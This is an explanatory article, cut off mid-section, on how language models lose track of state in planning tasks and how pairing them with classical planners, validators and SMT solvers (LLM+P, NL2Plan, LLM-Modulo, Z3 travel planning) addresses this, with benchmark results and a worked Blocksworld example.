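# Pairing language models with classical planners and solvers to prevent state-tracking errors

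## Planning problems, and how a language model loses track of the state

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that turns a given situation into a desired one. Typical problems include routing delivery trucks, moving a robot between rooms and restacking blocks on a table. Since the early 1970s, researchers have built programs for this called classical planners. A classical planner searches through a formal description of the problem, which a person normally has to write by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead take the problem in ordinary language and write the plan as text.

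Nothing guarantees that such a plan will work. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) found that only about 3% of the plans from models of the GPT-3 generation ran without errors and reached their goals. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in long plans they can still lose track of what their earlier actions changed and write a step that the situation no longer allows. Several research groups have therefore paired language models with planners and other symbolic software.

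### States, actions and plans

A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment; any fact outside the set counts as false. An *action* has *preconditions*, which must be true for the action to be possible, and *effects*, which are the facts it adds (makes true) or deletes (makes false). The *goal* is a set of facts that must be true at the end. A *plan* is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions are true just before that action and the final state satisfies the goal. *State tracking* means working out which facts are true after each action.

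One rule drives all of this. In the form that Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, give it, the new state is the old state minus the deleted facts plus the added facts:

s′ = (s \ deleted) ∪ added

The rule applies only if the preconditions hold in s. Every fact that the action does not mention carries over unchanged. (Some authors add first and delete second. The order matters only for an action that adds and deletes the same fact.)

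Planning researchers write these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates the two parts of a PDDL description with a delivery example. The domain file holds the general rules: there are trucks, cities and packages, and a truck can drive between connected cities. The problem file holds one task, such as a truck in Paris with a package that has to reach London. The simplest kind of description, in which each action has one fixed list of effects, is called STRIPS, after a 1971 system.

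### Blocksworld, worked through

Blocksworld is the standard small example. A hand moves blocks one at a time, and a block is "clear" when nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick-up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x |
| put-down x | holding x | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
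| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

At the start C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A, B on table; B, C clear; hand empty |
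| 1 | unstack C from A | A, B on table; A, B clear; holding C |
| 2 | put-down C | A, B, C on table; A, B, C clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick-up B | A, C on table; A, C clear; holding B |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A, C on table; A, B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick-up A | B on C; C on table; B clear; holding A |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

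A shorter plan has four actions: pick-up B, stack B on C, pick-up A, stack A on B. It reads well, mentions both parts of the goal, and is identical to the last four steps of the valid plan. But it fails at the third action, which requires A to be clear. After the second action, B is on C and C is still on A, so A is at the bottom of the tower. The error can be found only by tracking the state, which a list of actions does not show.

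### Four ways for a plan to go wrong

An *impossible action* is one whose preconditions do not hold when the plan reaches it, such as picking up A from under C. A *loop* returns the plan to a state it has already visited, as when the hand unstacks C from A and then stacks C on A again. A plan can also be legal at every step but *stop short of the goal*. For example, the first four steps of the six-step plan leave B on C but A on the table. Finally, a valid plan can be *longer than needed*. If a fourth block, D, is on the table, a plan that clears A, stacks A on D, stacks B on C, and then moves A from D to B takes eight actions when six would be enough.

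Impossible actions are the typical state-management failure, an error caused by a wrong or lost record of the current state. A misread rule can also cause them, and the plan alone does not always show which happened. An overlong plan is a search failure, since a model can have every fact right at every step and still miss the shorter route. Loops and unfinished plans can come from either kind of failure. A model that stops after four steps may have wrongly recorded A as already on B, or it may have had the facts right and found no way forward.

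An impossible action becomes obvious when someone tries to carry it out. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for executable plans, separates such immediate failures (chopping before fetching the knife) from latent ones, where every action can be carried out but damage spreads unnoticed and is sometimes irreparable. Blocksworld has no irreparable failures because the hand can undo any move.

The share of planning failures caused by lost state depends heavily on the task. *PlanningBench* (2026) sorts the failed answers of several models by their main error. Wrong calculations and assignments made up 61% to 84% of failures, while state-tracking errors made up at most 11.3%, the share for GPT-5.4. Each failure got only one label, and scheduling and allocation mistakes counted as wrong calculations, so a wrong number caused by an outdated record may have been counted there too. Even so, the figures are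 a reason not to blame every bad plan on lost state.

### What a model can track in a single pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a fixed number of layers and produces one more token. It then repeats the process with that token added. It keeps no separate table of facts to update after each action. To determine whether A is clear at step 40 of a plan, the model has to work it out from the starting description and the 39 actions since.

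Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the internal workings of models they had trained to give the order of objects after a series of rearrangements. They found that the models merged neighbouring rearrangements into groups, and those groups into larger ones, from layer to layer. They found no evidence that the models simulated the series step by step. Each layer can double the stretch of text that a group covers, so a model with a fixed number of layers can cover only a limited stretch.

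Theory also suggests that language models can lose track of state. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a text that swaps five balls two at a time, followed by a question about where one ball ends up. A transformer that answers straight after reading can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a highly parallel computation can finish in a constant number of stages. The five-ball problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe, without proof, is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer that answers this way can be correct for swap lists of every length. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model will fail.

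Written intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, change the picture. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much, depending on how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
| --- | --- |
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most slightly more |
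| about n | anything a finite automaton can, including the five-ball problem at any length |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), reports an even tighter limit for the second row: with standard attention and a realistic number of bits, a transformer that takes about log n steps stays inside TC⁰. Taking about n steps helps because, once the model has written down where all five balls are, it needs only that line and the next event to update their positions. These results describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, under idealised assumptions about attention, and training may not find that setting.

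Recent measurements fit the theory fairly well. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters two rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 cases right and mostly copied the latest rearrangement as its answer. With written steps, it got 96 right. Lee then had ten models follow 1,000 room swaps among five people by reasoning alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five test documents, while five of the other models solved one or none. Sonnet wrote about 28 to 31 tokens of reasoning per swap whether the document had 100 swaps or 1,000, which is the linear growth the theorem requires.

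Lee also tested reading separately from tracking. Seven models, including four that had failed on all five of the long documents, only had to list who swapped with whom, and a small program applied the swaps. All seven listed every swap correctly. The weak models could evidently read the events but made mistakes in combining them, although one of the four, Nemotron-3-Ultra, had failed because it reached its output limit before answering. Lee tested only five documents per length and works for a company that withholds part of the method, but the difference between the two conditions is too large to be due to chance.

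### Why Blocksworld is easier than swapping balls

The five-ball result does not carry straight over to planning. The instruction "swap balls 1 and 3" does not specify where the balls are, so its effect depends on everything that came before, whereas a STRIPS action specifies its effects. For example, "unstack C from A" makes A clear whatever happened earlier, provided the action was possible. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) point out that whether a fact is true therefore depends only on the last action that affected it. They construct a single-layer transformer, with one attention head per fact, that looks up this last action and so detects every impossible step.

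In many domains a model does not need the last action, because counting is enough. Sarrof and colleagues call a domain well-formed if every effect of an action changes the state whenever the action is possible. The four Blocksworld actions meet this definition. For example, the fact that A is clear starts out false. Unstacking C adds it, picking up A deletes it, and stacking A on B adds it back. Because the fact starts out false, additions minus deletions always gives its truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In the failed four-step plan, nothing adds the fact before the third step, so the count is zero and the step is impossible. Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn from short plans to check longer ones in well-formed domains. They cannot always do this for STRIPS in general, because an action may add a fact that is already true and make the count wrong. Actions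 whose effects depend on the current state are harder still.

Their experiments support this. They trained small transformers to judge plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. On Lights Out, a puzzle where pressing a lamp toggles it and its neighbours, the models did no better than chance. When the researchers rewrote the puzzle with a separate action for every combination of lamps on and off, the models were right every time. So the description of a problem can affect whether a transformer is able to judge its plans correctly.

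Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tested large commercial models on four levels of difficulty, described as operations in a computer program: setting a value once, overwriting it, changing it by reference to itself (add 5 to x), and swapping two variables. Models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families did well on the first two levels. On the other two, accuracy fell as the sequences grew, and came close to zero on the hardest. STRIPS problems over a fixed set of facts are mathematically at the second level, which suggests that current models can handle plain Blocksworld. When Lee reran part of the benchmark, output limits accounted for some of the decline. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 17 of the third-level items it finished, and its 13 misses were all items it did not finish. But output limits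 do not explain the whole decline, because GPT-6 Sol finished 28 of 30 items and got only one right.

### How small errors add up

Long plans are risky even for a model that rarely makes mistakes. If each step is right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the plan, then a plan of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to one half. The limit is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the feasible length about ten times longer.

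The calculation assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never corrected, but none of these assumptions is quite true. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Models made more new errors when the record contained more wrong answers, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, though the fitted departure from independence is modest.

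*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the opposite correction. It argues that only about 5% to 10% of the tokens in a long text depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If only ten steps in a hundred were hard, 99% accuracy on each of those ten would give the whole plan about a 90% chance of being correct. Which correction matters more for plans is unclear. Almost every step in a Blocksworld plan matters, so I expect the pessimistic figure to be more accurate there than in ordinary prose, unless the model checks its own work.

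### What planners, validators and solvers do

A classical planner keeps the table of facts that a transformer lacks. It starts from the initial state, applies the update rule to each possible action, stores the resulting states and continues until one of them satisfies the goal. Because the number of states grows rapidly with the number of objects, the planner uses a *heuristic*, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, to choose which state to explore next. A common way to get this estimate is to assume that actions never delete facts, which makes the problem much easier.

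A planner is *sound* if it returns only valid plans, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A language model on its own is neither. *Satisficing* planning accepts any valid plan, while *optimal* planning requires one of provably lowest cost, so an optimal planner has to rule out every cheaper alternative. Completeness assumes unlimited time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues allowed their planners 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes per problem, and compared them by *coverage*, the number of problems for which they found a valid plan within those limits.

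A validator checks a finished plan rather than searching for one. The best-known validator, VAL, replays the plan against the PDDL description and reports the first action whose preconditions fail, or a goal that the final state does not satisfy. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) uses VAL to separate plans with invalid actions from plans that miss the goal. A valid plan doesn't have to be short, so the eight-step detour over block D passes.

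Solvers instead take a list of unknowns and the constraints their values must satisfy. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles constraints that mix logic with arithmetic, such as "if the trip includes Rome, the hotel costs less than 100 euros". An integer-programming solver finds whole-number values that satisfy linear inequalities and minimize a total, such as cost. Either can also do classical planning, with one unknown for each fact and each action at every step. For the three blocks, with one action per step, such a solver would show that no five-step plan exists and return the plan above when allowed six steps.

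All of these guarantees hold only for the problem as described. If the PDDL file leaves out the rule that a block must be clear before it is lifted, a sound planner can return a plan that lifts A from under C.

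## The view that the model should translate and a planner should solve

One way to stop a language model from losing track of the state is to have other software track it. Language models are good at rewriting text in another form, while planners are good at search and compute every state exactly. On this view, the model should translate the user's request into a formal description, and a planner should find the plan. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) treat PDDL as a foreign language that the model translates into, and compare the planner to a calculator. They see no point in training a model on every possible planning problem when planners already exist.

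The paper's opening example is a typical state-management failure. GPT-4 was given a tower of blocks that ran, from bottom to top, b1, b2, b4, b3, b5. It had to rearrange them so that b4 sat on b1, b1 on b2, and b3 on b5. Its six moves match the planner's except for the fourth, which put b2 on b5 instead of on the table, even though its second move had already placed b3 on b5.

### Nine models against one planner

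Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, measured the gap across 93 problems in five domains. They gave nine language models the same PDDL files as Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner. The files were already formal, so the models had nothing to translate and only had to plan. Fast Downward, with a limit of ten minutes per problem, solved 91. The two best models solved 59 each:

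| Domain | Problems | Fast Downward | GPT-o1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barman (mixing drinks in clean glasses) | 14 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Blocks | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Elevator | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Satellite (calibrating and aiming instruments) | 20 | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Tidybot (robots clearing up a house) | 19 | 17 | 1 | 1 |

In Barman, GPT-o1's plans averaged 79 actions, of which about the first 45 could be carried out before the plan broke a rule. Goebel and Zips could not rule out that the perfect scores on Blocks and Elevator came from solutions the models had seen in training.

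Goebel and Zips blame the failures on poor resource management, lost state and broken constraints, and call for systems that combine language models with planners. They did not sort the failed plans by type of error, so the scores are better evidence of the gap than of its cause. GPT-o1's answers in Tidybot averaged fewer than five actions, apparently because it often concluded that no solution existed, which is different from losing track of the state partway through a plan. They also did not test a combined system. The models they tested date from June 2024 to February 2025, so the scores no longer describe the best models.

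### LLM+P, step by step

LLM+P is the plainest version of the combination:

1. A person writes the domain file, once for each domain. The person also supplies one worked translation, which consists of a small problem in English and the matching problem file.
2. The prompt contains that worked translation, the new problem in English, and an instruction to return only the problem file.
3. GPT-4 writes the problem file, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.
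4. Fast Downward reads both files and returns a list of actions, such as (unstack b5 b3).
5. GPT-4 turns the list back into English. Alternatively, a robot's control software carries it out.

In the vocabulary that Liu and colleagues used, the problem file for the three-block example with C on A would look like this:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (arm-empty) (on c a) (on-table a)
       (on-table b) (clear b) (clear c))
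(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

The model only has to state the facts that hold before the first action. The domain file defines what each action changes, and the planner applies those changes, so the model never has to work them out.

The worked translation was essential. Without it, GPT-4 invented a predicate (a template for facts, such as "x is on y") called "empty" when writing the five-block file, and left out the fact that b1 was on the table. When the prompt included the translation, GPT-4 produced a file that the planner could solve.

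Liu and colleagues tested the method on 20 problems in each of seven domains, using the version of GPT-4 available in September 2023 and a search limit of 200 seconds. The table gives the share of problems with a valid plan, whether or not it was the shortest. The prompts for GPT-4 on its own also included a worked example in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P without the worked translation | LLM+P |
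| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barman | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 0% | 90% |
| Floortile | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Storage | 25% | 0% | 85% |
| Termes | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld | 15% | 0% | 90% |

LLM+P solved 97 of the 140 problems, and GPT-4 alone solved 24. GPT-4 lost track of which blocks were clear and, in the bartending problems, reused shot glasses without washing them. Liu and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes actions and rates partial plans as it searches. It did worse than plain prompting. GPT-4 ranked the partial plans reasonably well but often failed to detect when one had reached the goal, and most runs timed out.

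Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the planner couldn't find a route across the floor. The scores also don't account for the human work of writing correct rules for all seven domains beforehand, which is usually the harder part of using a planner.

### Letting the model write the rules as well

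Later systems gave more of that work to the model. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the domain file one action at a time. Each prompt described the domain and one action in English, showed one or two Blocksworld actions as examples, and listed the predicates GPT-4 had defined so far, starting with none. GPT-4 returned the action's preconditions and effects, plus any new predicates and their descriptions.

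After writing the last action, GPT-4 rewrote all the actions using the full list of predicates, because an early action can depend on a predicate that GPT-4 has not yet defined. For example, it might write the rule for taking something out of a cupboard before it has defined a predicate for whether a cupboard is open.

Feedback then came from the validator VAL, which reported syntax errors, and from people, who reported factual errors. The people did not need to know PDDL, because GPT-4 translated the rules into English for them and turned their comments into changes to the file. One person pointed out that the robot can no longer pick up an item after mashing it.

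Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's first drafts of 41 actions. The household-robot domain, which had 22 of the actions, accounted for 53 of the errors. Three of the 59 were syntax errors and the other 56 were factual. In one case, the rule for picking up an object ignored anything stacked on top of it, the same kind of mistake that breaks the short Blocksworld plan. GPT-4 fixed all the factual errors after 59 comments. GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors and could not fix them all.

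With the corrected rules, Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of 27 household tasks and for all 21 delivery tasks. GPT-4 planning alone solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks. The remaining failures came from goals that GPT-4 had mistranslated. Guan and colleagues argue that correcting rules takes less work than correcting plans, because a person has to correct each new plan, while a corrected rule applies to every later task.

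Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024), in *NL2Plan*, start from a few sentences of English and split the modelling into stages. In a delivery task, the stages run as follows:

| Stage | What it produces |
| --- | --- |
| Type extraction | The kinds of object: truck, plane, package, city, location |
| Hierarchy construction | Trucks and planes are both vehicles |
| Action extraction | Load, drive and fly, described in English |
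| Action construction | PDDL rules and the predicates they need. Loading requires package and vehicle to be in the same place; afterwards the package is in the vehicle and no longer at that place |
| Task extraction | The objects, starting facts and goal |
| Planning | A plan from the classical planner LAMA, or "No plan found" |

GPT-4 does everything except the planning. Either a second instance of the model or the user can review each stage of GPT-4's work against a checklist. In early tests, GPT-4 tended to accept bad advice from its reviewer, so the prompts include an example in which part of the feedback is wrong and the corrected answer ignores that part. A separate program checks the PDDL for errors such as undefined predicates.

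NL2Plan solved 10 of 15 tasks, against 2 for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. Both approaches used GPT-4, which wrote the rules in the first and the plans in the second. Gestrin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 handles preconditions better when it considers one action in isolation, which fits the idea that it knew the rules but could not apply them throughout a plan. NL2Plan was not fully automatic in these tests, because the researchers generated each domain file from an easy task and added missing types, predicates and actions by hand for the harder household and tyre-changing tasks. Of its five failures, two ended in "No plan found" and three produced a wrong plan. Fifteen tasks are too few to say how often the pipeline would work elsewhere.

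Saraiva and Kirste's 2026 system, described in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, returns to LLM+P's division of labour, with a human-written domain file, but has the model build the problem through tool calls. Separate calls declare objects, starting facts and goals. Planning software stores the unfinished problem, rejects any call that does not fit the domain file, and returns the updated problem after each accepted change. The model therefore does not have to keep track of what it has already declared, just as it does not have to keep track of the state of the plan.

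One study tested two open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 122B and GPT-OSS 120B, on 2,550 problems from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. Between 98% and 100% of the models' translations matched the reference exactly, and 99% to 100% of the plans were valid. Accuracy barely fell even for problems with more than 300 declarations. But the English descriptions followed fixed templates, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would translate requests in people's own words.

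### Trips as lists of constraints

Some planning tasks involve little state but many choices that must fit together. One example is TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark of trip-planning tasks within the United States. Each answer must name the cities, transport, meals, sights and rooms for every day, and all the costs count against one budget. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the SMT solver Z3 for this task.

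One of their requests is for a five-day trip for three people from Atlanta to two cities in Minnesota, with a budget of $7,900 and no driving themselves. The language model first writes out in English the steps needed to encode the request, under headings such as dates, transport and budget. It then turns each step into Python code that looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and passes constraints to Z3. With three journeys and the days numbered 0 to 4, the constraints include:

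```
dates:      d1 = 0,  d3 = 4,  0 < d2 < 4
transport:  each journey uses exactly one of flight, own car, taxi
            own car = false for all three journeys
budget:     journeys + meals + rooms <= 7900
```

Here d1, d2 and d3 are the days of travel. The model turns the values that Z3 finds into an itinerary.

If no such values exist, Z3 returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a set of constraints that cannot all be true together. The code labels each constraint so that the core is readable. For a trip from St. Petersburg to Rockford, the label showed that the first journey had no valid flight. The model looked up flights, confirmed that there were none on that route, and suggested another destination. The user still has to decide which requirement to give up, and can accept the suggestion, reject it or make a different one. The model then edits the code and runs Z3 again.

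Hao and colleagues tried this on 39 impossible requests for international trips, with simulated users who refused to change a particular preference, such as their budget or airline. Within 20 rounds, the system found a workable trip in 81.6% of cases on average. A version without the solver succeeded in 25.2%, but it had only one attempt, so part of the difference comes from the extra rounds.

For requests that could be met, they counted an answer as correct only if it satisfied every constraint. The results on the benchmark's 180 validation requests were:

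| Method | Correct trips |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 4.4% |
| o1-preview alone | 10.0% |
| Mistral-Large with Z3 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with Z3 | 93.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus with Z3 | 93.3% |

On the 1,000 test requests, Claude 3 Opus with Z3 reached 93.9%. The models working alone had all the necessary travel data in the prompt, so they did not fail for lack of information. But the comparison is still uneven, because the prompts for the solver version contained three worked requests and human-written code for nearly every kind of constraint in the benchmark, which comes close to supplying a domain file. When GPT-4o reworded all the prompts, the score with GPT-4 fell only to 86.7%, so the result does not depend on exact phrasing.

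### Travel planning since then

Systems built around language models have since caught up on TravelPlanner. *TriFlow* (2025) describes a group of agents that retrieve data, draft a trip and revise it up to eight times. With GPT-4o, the system got 91.1% of the validation requests right, level with the solver method. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), a model writes down what should be true after each step and then checks whether it is. Its trips met all of the user's hard constraints, such as budget and room type, in 93.8% of cases. That is an easier standard than a fully correct trip, which must also follow commonsense rules such as not repeating a restaurant. Both systems add a good deal of structure around the model, and scores are lower without it. Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)*, a web page of published scores, listed GPT-5-Chat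 at 38.7% with direct prompting in April 2026.

Supporters of the solver approach still cite the older scores. *CRAFT* (2026), a route-planning system in which the model parses the request and writes code for a fixed program to run, justifies this design partly by the 0.6% that GPT-4 scored on TravelPlanner in 2024. It makes a better argument when it criticizes the benchmark for looking up travel times in a table, which lets a system get a perfect score without working out a route.

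On newer benchmarks, budgets and dates are no longer the main difficulty. *Trip+* (2026) scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's valid plans at 0.95 or higher out of 1 on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but 99% of those plans had pacing problems, such as overfull days or too little rest. In *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 correctly turned down 97.0% of impossible requests, a task for which Hao and colleagues needed a solver. It produced fully satisfactory plans for only 46.2% of the possible requests. Most of its failures involved unmet needs, including some the traveller had only implied.

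A solver can help with such needs only if someone turns them into constraints, and this is where the method has done worst. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, studied more than 300,000 requests to a travel-planning service. Only 22.4% of users filled in the kind of detailed checklist that TravelPlanner assumes. Another 39.3% gave little more than a destination and a length of stay, and 38.3% wrote a request in their own words. The researchers then compared GPT-5.4 alone with two solver-based systems that used the same model. The table shows the share of answers that passed a basic check, which covers the answer's structure and whether its names and times match the travel data:

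| Method, all with GPT-5.4 | Destination and length of stay, plus set preferences | Free-form requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 82.2% | 89.4% |
| TTG (solver-based) | 37.1% | 12.8% |
| NESY (solver-based) | 58.0% | 1.8% |

The few solver-based answers that passed this check almost always passed the next one too, on opening hours and the order of events. The trouble came earlier, when the systems turned vague wishes into hard constraints and left the solver with too many to satisfy. Qu and colleagues work mostly at Trip.com, which runs a fine-tuned language model in the service, and neither solver-based system is the one from Hao and colleagues. But the gap between 89% and 2% is too large to explain by tuning alone. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) similarly criticizes solver-based methods for having trouble extracting accurate information from ordinary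 language.

### What exactly the planner guarantees

Soundness and completeness hold only for the formal description the planner or solver receives. They carry over to the real task only if that description matches the task's actual rules and goal, at least in the parts the plan relies on.

Hao and colleagues write that their system is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, but this holds only for the constraints the model has encoded, and only without a time limit. They stopped Z3 after 30 minutes, and 1.3% of the TravelPlanner requests ran out of time. Gestrin and colleagues are more exact, calling the final plan "sound for the task model".

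A description can be too strict, so that the planner finds no plan for a task that has one, as with the unconnected tiles in Floortile, or too loose, so that the planner returns a plan that does not work. In one of Hao and colleagues' extra tasks, the system had to pick ten different blocks with the highest total score. In 2 of 25 cases, the model left out the rule that the blocks must be different, and the solver picked the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly. A loose description is more dangerous because the solver reports success despite the error, and VAL would also accept the plan if it checked against the same faulty description.

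The final translation back into English isn't guaranteed to be accurate either. In LLM+P, the language model writes the version of the plan that the user reads, and no program checks it against the planner's output.

Even a problem description with no mistakes leaves out most of what people want. Guan and colleagues noticed that Fast Downward sometimes had the household robot put a knife on a toaster. No rule forbade this, but GPT-4 rarely did it when it planned alone. In Hao and colleagues' sample answer for the Minnesota trip, the three travellers take a 16-hour-26-minute taxi ride from Atlanta to Minneapolis and another of more than 17 hours to get home. The list of constraints limits the cost of a journey but not its length.

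## The view that the model should propose and an external program should check

A planner needs a formal description of the task that is complete enough to search. Checking a finished plan requires a less complete description, so a short program can add up the cost of a trip or replay a list of moves, even for a task that no planner covers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) build on this difference in *Position*. In their scheme, the language model guesses a plan, external programs test it, and any errors go back to the model in a new prompt. They call it LLM-Modulo, after the "modulo theories" of SMT solvers.

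Supporters of this view think the translation approach wastes the model's knowledge by using the model as a "glorified translator". It also limits the user to problems that a planner's input language can express and that the planner can search in reasonable time. Checkers are easier to combine than planners, since one program can check the budget and another the timetable without either handling the whole task.

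### The loop

```
prompt = the problem + the required format
repeat up to N times:
    plan   = the model's answer to prompt
    errors = the critics' objections to plan
    if no hard critic objects: return plan
    prompt = the problem + plan + errors
return "no plan found"
```

*Hard critics* test a plan's correctness, including its preconditions, timetable and budget. VAL can run these tests for PDDL problems, and a simulator can run them elsewhere. *Style critics* judge qualities such as whether a plan fits the user's preferences. A language model may act as a style critic, because the plan's correctness does not depend on its judgment. A hard critic for cost would accept the 16-hour taxi ride to Minneapolis, but a style critic might flag it.

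Critics can give more or less detail. For the failed four-step Blocksworld plan, the least helpful message is "wrong, try again". A better one identifies the first error, which is that the third action picks up A when A is not clear. A more detailed message lists every error, including the attempt to stack A when the hand is not holding it. A constructive critic also suggests unstacking C first.

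Kambhampati and colleagues also give the model several jobs outside the guessing:

- converting a plan into the format that each critic needs
- helping the user complete a vague request
- helping an expert write the domain rules that a critic such as VAL uses
- writing code for critics, and suggesting which critics a task needs

People help with the rules once per domain and with the request once per problem, but they stay out of the loop in which the model proposes and the program checks. One reason is the time it would take. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) gives another, the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Similarly, a person who knows the right answer and keeps prompting the model until it gives that answer may be doing the planning without noticing.

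In early tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, feedback from VAL raised the share of solved Blocksworld problems to 82% within 15 rounds. The share reached 70% in Logistics, a delivery domain, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts. The model rarely produced anything close to a valid plan in Mystery Blocksworld.

### What the loop guarantees

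If the hard critics are sound, every plan the loop returns is valid under the rules they apply. Wrong rules cause the same problems here as they do for a planner. The loop is not guaranteed to return a plan, because the model must first guess one that passes.

The loop also can't distinguish an impossible task from a run of bad guesses, whereas a complete planner can sometimes prove that no plan exists. The model is little help in recognising impossible tasks. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues gave o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

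How much does retrying help? If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The loop therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 1 − 0.17 = 0.83.

Real attempts fall well short of this. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, sent GPT-4 the same prompt again and again, without feedback, until an external checker accepted an answer. They used 100 problems for each of four tasks. Besides the two Blocksworld versions, these were Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24) and graph colouring (colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match). The third column applies the formula to the score in the second:

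| Task | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured | 25 attempts, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 14% |

Failures cluster because some problems are much harder for the model than others. Suppose it solves a third of the problems with probability 0.9 and can never solve the rest. Its average on one attempt is 0.3, but five attempts solve only a third of the problems, instead of the 83% expected if every problem had a 0.3 chance of being solved on each attempt. Retrying fixes an occasional slip but does little when the model misunderstands a rule, because it will probably misunderstand the rule again.

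### Can the model check its own plans?

A loop would be much easier to build if the model could act as its own hard critic. Many researchers expected this to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati replies that this applies to algorithms, and that if a language model retrieves likely text instead of running an algorithm, there is no particular reason to expect it to be better at checking than at solving.

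Stechly and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-4 criticise its own answers and try again, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with two kinds of feedback from an external checker:

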